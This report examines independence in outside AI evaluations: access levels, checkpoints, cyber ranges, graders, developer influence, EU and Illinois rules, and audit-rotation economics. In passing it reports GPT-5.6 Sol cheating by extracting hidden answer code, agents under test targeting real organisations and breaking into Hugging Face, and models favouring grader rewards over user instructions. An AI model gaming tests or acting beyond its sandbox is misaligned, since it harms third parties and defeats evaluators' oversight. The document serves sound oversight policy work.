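# Provider rotation and multi-sourcing as safeguards for independent AI evaluation

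## What does an independent AI evaluation depend on, and who supplies it?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers, the companies that train the models, run many of these tests themselves. They also let outsiders run some, since a company that wants to sell a model has an interest in finding it safe. These outsiders include government institutes, non-profit research groups and a few specialist firms. Much of their work concerns dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon.

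An evaluator can be legally separate from a developer and still depend on it. The evaluator needs the model, computers to run the test, tasks to set and software to mark the results, and each has a supplier. (EU law reserves the word "provider" for the developer.) The evaluator is also a supplier, of evaluation work, and may grow close to a developer it has served for years. Other fields have addressed this kind of dependence in two ways. Rotation limits how long one supplier may serve. For example, EU law requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after a fixed term. Multi-sourcing spreads the work over several suppliers, as public bodies often do when they buy goods. Whether either approach would protect AI evaluations, and how much expertise, continuity and money it would sacrifice, depends on who supplies what.

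Developers currently have most of the control over independent AI evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. The few with more usually worked under bespoke, confidential contracts and relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a similar situation in milder terms. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results, and that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely.

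### One test from start to finish

In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its capabilities had jumped so far that Anthropic decided against general release and gave the model only to chosen partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well the model could attack computer networks and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

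Such a test begins with an agreement. The public rarely sees the terms, but METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, described the terms of its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published report. Only the developer can permit such a test, and it can refuse. Anthropic declined to let AISI test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

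Next the developer hands over a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one moment in its training. The choice of checkpoint can greatly affect the results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed AISI's main simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer one completed it in 6 of 10 and also completed a second simulation that the first had not. The developer also controls the safeguards around the checkpoint. Commercial models run behind filters that block dangerous requests, and AISI, as a trusted tester, can have these switched off to see what the model can do without them. Other tests need the safeguards that customers will actually get, and an evaluator may be unable to confirm that it has them. AISI could not verify the final configuration for GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and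 the broken state of government evals* (2026).

The model then needs a host, a company that runs it on its own computers and sells access to it, usually through an API (a connection by which one program sends queries to another). Before release, the developer normally hosts the model itself. After release, evaluators may have a choice of hosts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for example, named Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service alongside OpenAI's own API. Somebody also has to pay to run the model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) for each attempt at its main simulation, so ten attempts could use a billion. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. Such support is a substantial gift in kind for a small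 evaluator.

An AI agent told to attack a network needs one it can attack safely. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute builds such networks. It installs a hypervisor (software that divides one machine into many simulated ones) on powerful physical servers, then creates virtual machines connected like those in a corporate network. AISI preferred this to the simpler containers common in hacking contests because it wanted Windows machines, firewalls and realistic monitoring. Other evaluators could buy or rent the same equipment, but running it safely is harder. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in July 2026, agents under test targeted real people and organisations through an internet connection that AISI had deliberately left open.

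The tasks came in two kinds. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. A cyber range is a larger simulation in which the attacker must chain many steps. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

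AISI describes the range as its own work, but it had help from the security firm SpecterOps. The firm's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, includes AISI's thanks for its expertise in designing and building the ranges used in the institute's research on multi-step attacks. Substitutes include the dozens of ready-made scenarios that SpecterOps sells and Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of tasks built around whole attacks. The training company Hack The Box also opened a range for AI agents in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025). Ten months before that launch, Ghanem said that the ranges on the market were poorly suited to the models of the time, because their makers had designed them for training people or testing older kinds of AI. He also thought that few good ranges existed because the engineers able to build them were busy defending real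 networks. The market has grown since, but engineers are probably still in short supply.

Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score because a program only has to check for the right string. Longer tasks need intermediate goals or an automatic grader, often an AI model, that reads the record of what the agent did. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* to check such graders against human judgement on a representative sample. In a related use, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of cheating or deliberate underperformance. Using an AI grader makes the evaluation depend on the grader's developer, which may also be the developer of the model under test.

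Scoring rules can affect an evaluation's result more than anything else it depends on. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways for the same model, computers and tasks. It was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, when METR excluded the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

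All this work requires people who can do it quickly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Even three weeks usually leaves no time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. An evaluator must therefore start with working tools and staff who already know them, which favours the previous evaluator.

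The last product is the report, which the evaluator writes. The agreement from the first step may determine how much of it others can read. AISI warned in its report that its ranges lack active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so success on them does not prove that the model could attack a well-defended system.

### How deep the access goes

"Access" covers very different arrangements, which Charnock and colleagues sort by depth. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets evaluators see all of the model's internal activity and alter it.

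The paper combines these depths with the amount of inside information supplied, such as details of the training data or the developer's own test results:

- **AL1:** black-box access and minimal information.
- **AL2:** grey-box access and substantial information.
- **AL3:** white-box access and comprehensive information.

Even favoured evaluators rank low on this scale. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, all of which counts as black-box access. Deeper access reveals dangerous behaviour that queries alone miss, but it requires more work from the developer's staff and exposes more of the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues also note that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Each new evaluator, whether an addition or a replacement, increases the number of people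 who know such secrets.

### Which layers have alternatives

The table lists the layers of an advanced cyber evaluation of a closed model. The supplier counts are rough estimates, and other fields, such as biology, may have fewer.

| Layer | Typical supplier | Realistic alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and contract terms | Developer | None |
| Checkpoint, with safeguards off | Developer | None |
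| Inside information on training and internal tests | Developer | None |
| Host | Developer before release, cloud companies as well afterwards | None before release; two for GPT-6 Astra after it |
| Isolated computers | Evaluator, on its own or rented servers | Many |
| Tasks and ranges | Evaluator, specialist firms, public collections | Perhaps three to five for advanced ranges, dozens for simple question sets |
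| Scoring software | Evaluator, often with a developer's model as grader | Several |
| Evaluation staff | Government institutes, non-profits, a few firms | Perhaps five to ten organisations |

The zeros at the top arise because only the developer can supply a closed model. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, and the developer of a closed model does not publish them, so nobody else can produce that model. A cloud company that hosts it offers another way to access the model, but still depends on what the developer chose to hand over. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model. According to its list of past evaluations, METR tested the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with no company involvement, but tested GPT-4.5 in partnership with its developer in the same month as DeepSeek-V3.

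In the lower rows of the table, an evaluator with enough money and time can change suppliers, and a developer or regulator can change evaluators, so rotation and multi-sourcing can be applied there.

### What rotation and multi-sourcing mean

Rotation is a rule that requires a client to replace a supplier, or a named person at the supplier, after a fixed term. In AI evaluation, it could apply to organisations, so that a developer would have to engage a new evaluator every few years. It could apply to people, so that the evaluator stays but its lead tester changes. It could also apply to tools, so that the same team retires its task set, range or grading model on a schedule. Tenure is the length of time a supplier or person has served the same client.

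Multi-sourcing means obtaining the same good or service from two or more suppliers. Parallel suppliers work at the same time, as when AISI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, each examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A reserve supplier is under contract to step in if the main one fails or withdraws. Joint suppliers share a single piece of work and the responsibility for it. Brundage and colleagues suggest such consortia for cases where no single organisation has all the expertise an audit needs.

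Provider rotation and multi-sourcing are both meant to serve independence, which auditors divide into two kinds. Independence in fact is actual freedom from pressure on one's findings, and independence in appearance is outsiders' belief in that freedom. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows how far the two can diverge. METR understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions and softened no wording as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. Readers can see that right in the contract, but they have only METR's word that it wasn't used. METR itself warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

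An evaluator can lose independence without being pressured if it relies on evidence from the company it is evaluating. After cheating spoiled its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR still judged that the model was not far beyond other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. There is no sign that OpenAI pressured METR. A new evaluator in METR's place would have faced the same gap in evidence.

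These threats differ, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. Rotation might loosen an evaluator's overly close relationship with a developer, but each new evaluator would still have to ask that developer for access. A reserve host or range might keep a test going when a supplier withdraws. Parallel evaluators might catch each other's mistakes, but if they share a component, such as a grading model, they could all miss the same fault, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

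The drawbacks of rotation and multi-sourcing also vary by layer. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable between models, though it knows the cap understates what they can do. A new supplier with new tasks would break that comparability unless the old and new suppliers both kept some unchanged "anchor" tasks to link their results. A new team would also spend part of its week of access learning the tools, and a second team would need its own tokens, servers and scarce engineers. Rotation or multi-sourcing is justified only if it adds enough independence to outweigh these drawbacks, given that the developer still decides which model to provide and when.

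## How can a supplier bias or block an evaluation, and what do present rules require?

A developer has more ways to influence an evaluation than any other supplier, because it supplies the model and usually picks the evaluator as well. It can hire a lenient evaluator, refuse or later withdraw access to the model, and limit how much of the findings the public sees. A developer or one of its rivals can also buy the company that makes the testing tools. Bias can also arise without anyone intending it, since an evaluator who has worked with the same people for years may come to trust them too readily. There are documented cases of all of these, but most show only that a supplier could have changed a finding, not that it did.

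### Choosing and paying the evaluator

The developer of a closed model decides who can evaluate it before release. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes further, stating that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they selected. That is too strong, since AISI is a government body and METR has tested open-weight models without being invited.

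That choice matters most when the developer also decides what happens to the results. Scale AI, a company best known for preparing training data, announced an agreement to serve as the first independent evaluator for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Developers of any size could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. This spared the government the cost of building its own test facilities, but it also let developers keep poor results private. Adding evaluators might worsen this problem, since a developer with five private results can publish the most favorable one.

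A supplier can also gain influence over a test by paying for it. Epoch AI, a research group, released a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch acknowledged the funding only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch later explained that its contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement sooner, and that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model and different amounts of computing, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI misused the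 answers, but outsiders had no good way to rule that out at the time.

A developer can also shape an evaluation by defining the evaluator's task. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. A company can reasonably say where it wants help, but an evaluator who wants to examine other areas still needs the company's permission.

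### Withholding or withdrawing the model

In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models. Anthropic, whose terms forbid customers to build competing products, complained that OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and later that month the two companies published safety tests of each other's models. The dispute still showed that the developer decides what counts as testing and can cut off access at once.

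The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shut out evaluators without singling any out, because most rely on ordinary customer access. AISI tested the model, but evaluators without access could not check what Anthropic, its partners and AISI reported.

Developers can also grant access but leave out the parts that matter. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate from inside its offices for six days. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the investigators could not query the model involved or directly reach the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An evaluator's access shapes its entire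 method, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes, so missing access can leave gaps in the findings that few readers notice.

The Hugging Face investigation was an early example of an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's. In November 2026 OpenAI began a larger pilot with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of that.

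The prospect of losing access may be enough to make an evaluator soften a report. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes a hypothetical evaluator who fears he will lose a job offer and his next invitation if his evaluation is anything less than glowing. A real case would be hard to document because the developer would not have to say anything.

### Controlling what the public reads

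METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data but kept the right to redact any of it from the published report. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible.

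METR had secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These measures help, but readers who can't see the redacted evidence can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

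Redaction rights did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably not have published that. In this case, the redaction clause mainly left outsiders with weaker evidence to check, and any other evaluator who signed the same contract would have had the same problem.

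Developers can also influence when findings are published. Constantin reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This is sensible when the report describes a security hole, but it also means the public may first read about a fault when the developer can already say it is fixed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work at OpenAI. That right protects readers from mistaking a narrow evaluation for a broad one, even when they can't see everything the evaluator saw.

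### Owning the tools, or the evaluator

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses such as data leaks and susceptibility to hidden malicious instructions. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, relied on its tools, according to the announcement. OpenAI planned to build the technology into its platform for AI agents and keep developing the free, open-source version.

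A company that tests OpenAI's models with Promptfoo would then depend on OpenAI to maintain the tool. OpenAI could neglect checks that make its models look bad, or make the tool work best with its own products. There is no sign that it has done either. The code is open, so users can inspect it or continue from an older copy, which makes this a fairly mild case.

Scale AI's customers had less protection. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI, which was already winding down its work with Scale, ended it. These customers mainly bought training data, and the worry was that their orders would reveal their research plans to a competitor. They could leave because other companies sold similar data. Meta's stake also raised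 a problem for Scale's role as an evaluator, because a developer now owned nearly half of a company that had agreed to test developers' models for the government.

Ownership can also bias an evaluation against a developer. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. He adds that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even if it has none, readers might question an unfavourable Goodfire report on OpenAI because OpenAI's main rival had invested in the company. Independence rules written for the usual concern, that evaluators will be too lenient, can miss this risk.

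### Long contact

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI builds on an existing relationship, and people who have solved hard problems together tend to give each other the benefit of the doubt. The two had already worked together on training meant to prevent "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and on how the risk of scheming changes during later training. Six of Apollo's staff will spend four months inside the company, looking at its training, evaluations and internal use of models.

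The same history can make an evaluator better at the job. According to Apollo Research, its joint work with OpenAI showed that models could increasingly favour what a grader seemed to reward over users' instructions as one stage of training went on. The result was unflattering to OpenAI, and an evaluator without that history would probably have struggled to get it. Apollo's case therefore documents a close relationship with OpenAI but no resulting bias.

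Staff also move between AI developers and evaluators. Bak-Coleman mentions someone who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. He also cites METR's disclosure that one of the people assessing Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Neither case shows that the person altered a finding. Because so few organisations are qualified, excluding everyone with such ties might leave hardly anyone to do the evaluations.

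### What the EU requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

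The developer appoints the evaluator, and Appendix 3.5 does not limit the evaluator's tenure or require a second organisation. The exception for failed searches would complicate any rotation rule, because a developer that had to keep replacing its evaluators could more easily run out of qualified candidates and proceed without one. The code also leaves open some questions about who qualifies. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop on this subject.

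The AI Act itself gives the Commission a stronger power. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it needs to investigate EU-wide risks. It can appoint outside experts, who must be independent of every AI developer, including rivals of the one being evaluated. It can demand access to the model through an API or more directly, including to its source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since 2 August 2026.

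Under Article 92, the Commission rather than the developer chooses the evaluator, and a developer that refuses access can face a penalty. Neither rotation nor multi-sourcing can achieve either result, and Article 92 does not require them. Article 92 is a power to investigate, and the Commission does not have to use it on every new model.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to hire an auditor begins a year later, so no developer has yet had to commission an audit under it. The law will apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train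 models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* relies on financial separation and disclosure. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The audit report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

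The audit provision lets the developer choose the auditor. It requires one auditor a year but does not limit how many years the same one may serve. Its ban on financial interests covers only the developer and the auditor, so it would not apply to a rival's investment, such as Anthropic's in Goodfire. The Act does not define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether free computing counts. The developer can also redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security, and even the attorney general receives the redacted version.

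An audit under the Act also need not include independent model testing. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act, including its own published safety framework, and examines the developer's internal controls.

### Voluntary standards and proposals

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published its AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard comes with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Under section 2.2, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 calls for the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

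Bak-Coleman argues that these clauses leave large gaps. The checklist covers evaluation staff who concurrently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not someone who resigned last month or has a job offer from either. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A rival could also control the evaluator without breaching section 2.2, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the rival held. His criticism of the time limits seems right, and the forum could fix them by adding a sentence. Neither clause restricts tenure or requires a second evaluator.

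Disclosure is also less useful when the contract stays secret. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to examine twelve evaluation projects, but judged access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were not public.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that no leading AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or reward it for particular findings. Evaluators should also have funding they can count on after an unflattering report. The letter also calls for multi-sourcing, in which developers embed several evaluation organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ.

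A developer could satisfy that request by giving each organisation a separate subject. OpenAI's pilot partly resembles this. Apollo is studying whether models try to undermine human control, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (its tests for behaviour such as deception). Assigning evaluators to different subjects brings in more expertise but doesn't provide a second opinion on any one subject.

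Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods during which someone leaving a developer could not audit it and someone leaving an auditor could not join a developer. They urge work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Their summary of these safeguards does not include compulsory rotation or a second, separate auditor.

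### What rotation and multi-sourcing could reach

No rule or standard described here requires a developer to change evaluators after a fixed term, and only the forum, in its letter, asks for more than one evaluator. This might be an oversight, but rotation and multi-sourcing also can't prevent many of the documented threats. A second evaluator may have to accept the same redaction clause as the first, and neither safeguard can make a developer hand over a model or show that the checkpoint matches the product.

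Replacement evaluators may also come from a small group of connected organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces shared funders and staff among the forum's twelve members, including a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Switching between these organisations would end one working relationship but might not bring in an evaluator with different funders.

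The ratings below are judgements about what each safeguard could do in principle.

| Threat | Rotation | Multi-sourcing | Other measures that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long contact makes the evaluator too trusting | Yes, this is its main purpose | Partly, if one evaluator is new to the developer | Cooling-off periods, for staff who change sides |
| A developer or rival owns a testing tool | Partly, if the next tool has a different owner | Yes, where independent tools exist | Open-source code |
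| A rival has a stake in the evaluator | Partly, if the successor has no such tie | Partly, if the others have no such tie | Disclosure under AEF-1 |
| The developer picks a lenient evaluator | Little, if it also picks the successor | Partly, if every evaluator publishes | Appointment by the Commission under Article 92 |
| The evaluator wants more fees or another invitation | Partly, because a fixed term rules out immediate renewal | Little, if the developer pays and invites them all | Illinois's ban on pay tied to results; secure funding |
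| Staff hope for a job with the developer | No | No | Cooling-off periods |
| The developer refuses or withdraws a closed model | No | No | Fines under the AI Act |
| The developer supplies an unrepresentative checkpoint or too little information | No | No | Commission demands for deeper access |
| The developer redacts or delays findings | No | No, if all accept the same terms | Narrow redaction rights; the right to disclose redactions |

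## Why would a limited term protect independence, and what would it cost?

The theory behind rotation comes from company auditing, where an outside firm checks a company's accounts for investors but the company hires and pays that firm. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) calls this one of the two most cited definitions.

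The definition multiplies the chance that an auditor finds a serious fault by the chance that the auditor then reports it. An auditor who finds 80% of serious faults and reports 90% of those reports 72% of all serious faults. An AI evaluator likewise has to discover that a model is dangerous and then be willing to say so. A limited term is meant to make evaluators more willing to report danger, but it can also reduce their chance of finding it.

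### What the client can threaten

*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises a companion paper in which DeAngelo explained the pressure on auditors. She argued that the first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the business works. After that, the incumbent can do the job more cheaply than any newcomer, so it can charge more than its costs and still keep the client. It earns this extra profit, or rent, each year, but only while it keeps that client. Firms bidding for a new client foresee the rent, so they compete by offering the first audit below cost. The winner then needs to keep the client for years to recover its loss.

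The client can therefore threaten to dismiss an auditor who is about to report something unwelcome. Dismissal would cost the auditor all the rent it still expects. In an example from *Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014), an auditor who expects $10 a year for ten years has $100 at stake, and a rule that forces it out after five years reduces that to $50.

A fuller calculation allows for the fact that people value later money less. Let q be the yearly rent and d the value today of one unit received a year from now. After year t of a T-year term, T − t payments remain. They are worth q(d + d² + … + dᵀ⁻ᵗ), which adds up to:

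q · d(1 − dᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − d)

With q = 1, d = 0.9 and a ten-year term, the rent at stake is about 5.5 after year 1, 3.7 after year 5, 0.9 after year 9 and zero after year 10. Without a limit, it is 9.0 after every year. The limit therefore reduces the client's leverage by about two-fifths after year 1 and removes it entirely after year 10.

The client's hold over the auditor is strongest just after the first year, when the auditor also knows the client least, and every rotation repeats this situation. Ewelt-Knauer, Gold and Pott (2012), in *What Do We Know About Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation?*, report the argument that auditors who constantly have to recoup start-up costs might be more lenient towards management.

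Protection from dismissal would help more in those early years. In Belgium, according to Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues, a client appoints its auditor for three years and cannot dismiss it during that time. If the client also could not renew the appointment, the auditor would have no rent at stake from the first day, because nothing it reported could change how long it stayed. A term limit alone only rules out renewal after the final year.

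### Why the threat may fail, and rotation backfire

However, DeAngelo also argued that a large audit firm has more to lose from cheating than a small one, because an auditor caught hiding a fault for one client could lose its others. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found some support for this. Auditors reported more conservatively on larger clients, which the paper attributed to their wish to protect their reputations.

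Suppose an auditor has ten clients, each worth 9 in future rent, and would lose all ten if outsiders discovered that it had hidden a fault. Reporting the fault costs it one client for certain, or 9 out of 90. Hiding the fault therefore pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10%.

Now suppose that every client has a ten-year limit and that the auditor has one client in each year of the term. Together the ten clients are worth only about 31. The newest accounts for 5.5 of that, so the auditor gains by hiding that client's faults whenever the chance of exposure is below about 18%. This threshold falls to 3% for the client in its ninth year and to zero for the one in its tenth, but the average across the ten is still 10%. In this example the limit moves the temptation from old clients to new ones without reducing it overall, because it shrinks both the client's threat and the auditor's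 stake in its own reputation.

*Mandatory Rotation of Company Auditors* (Arruñada and Paz-Ares, 1997) similarly concluded that rotation would probably weaken the incentives for independence, at least for diversified auditors. *Does Mandatory Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?* (Summer, 1998) used game theory to model the question. Companies borrow money for projects that are either safe or risky, and an auditor tells the lenders which. Some auditors are always honest, while others will certify a risky project as safe for a share of the interest the client saves, if that pays better than telling the truth. When a project certified as safe defaults, lenders learn that the auditor lied, and the client has to hire a new one.

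Summer's game lasts two periods. Without rotation, a dishonest auditor tells the truth at least some of the time in the first period, to protect the rent it hopes to earn in the second. If the law forces a change after every period, that rent disappears and the dishonest auditor always lies. This is the harshest possible rotation rule, and a ten-year term would leave most of the early rent in place. Summer's result therefore identifies a real danger but is little help in estimating its size under a long term.

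*Disciplining Role of Auditor Tenure and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (Dordzhieva, 2022) also derives conditions under which rotation would harm independence. But Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues found that most theoretical papers up to 2012 favoured rotation on this point, especially where a few firms dominate the market and clients need very specialised work. Both conditions hold in AI evaluation. The main concern in the opposing papers was the last years of an engagement. In theory, then, whether rotation protects independence depends on how likely outsiders are to catch a dishonest auditor.

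### What a newcomer misses

Even if rotation makes evaluators more willing to report faults, they may find fewer. Lennox points out that an auditor can't easily transfer much of what it learns about one client to another, so some knowledge is lost at each change. In AI evaluation, general testing skills would carry over, but familiarity with one developer's training methods, internal tools and monitoring would be harder to reuse.

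An evaluator who must leave soon also has less reason to learn about a developer's systems. Suppose that studying them takes 2 units of effort and is worth 0.5 units in every later year. The formula for rent gives a total benefit of 4.5 with no term limit, so the study is always worthwhile. Under a ten-year limit, the benefit is 2.1 after year 4 but only 1.8 after year 5, so an evaluator who hasn't studied the systems by then never will. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2025) examines a related problem among Italian audit partners.

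The table below combines the two halves of DeAngelo's definition, using invented numbers. Two evaluators each find 40% of serious faults in their first year and could eventually find 80%. The fast learner closes 80% of the remaining gap each year, and the slow learner closes 15%. Both report 95% of the faults they find in the first year, and this share falls by three percentage points a year as they come to trust the developer. The fall reflects only familiarity, because the rent at stake shrinks as the term runs out. The "average caught" columns give the average yearly share of faults both found and reported if the term ended in that year and a similar newcomer took over.

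| Year | Reports a fault once found | Fast learner finds | Fast learner: average caught | Slow learner finds | Slow learner: average caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% | 38.0% | 40% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 72% | 52.1% | 46% | 40.2% |
| 4 | 86% | 80% | 60.6% | 55% | 43.4% |
| 6 | 80% | 80% | 62.1% | 62% | 45.4% |
| 8 | 74% | 80% | 61.7% | 67% | 46.5% |
| 10 | 68% | 80% | 60.5% | 71% | 46.9% |
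| 12 | 62% | 80% | 58.9% | 73% | 46.8% |

The best term is six years for the fast learner and ten for the slow one. A term that is too short does more damage than one that is too long. Replacing the fast learner after two years instead of six loses 10 percentage points, while replacing it after ten loses less than 2.

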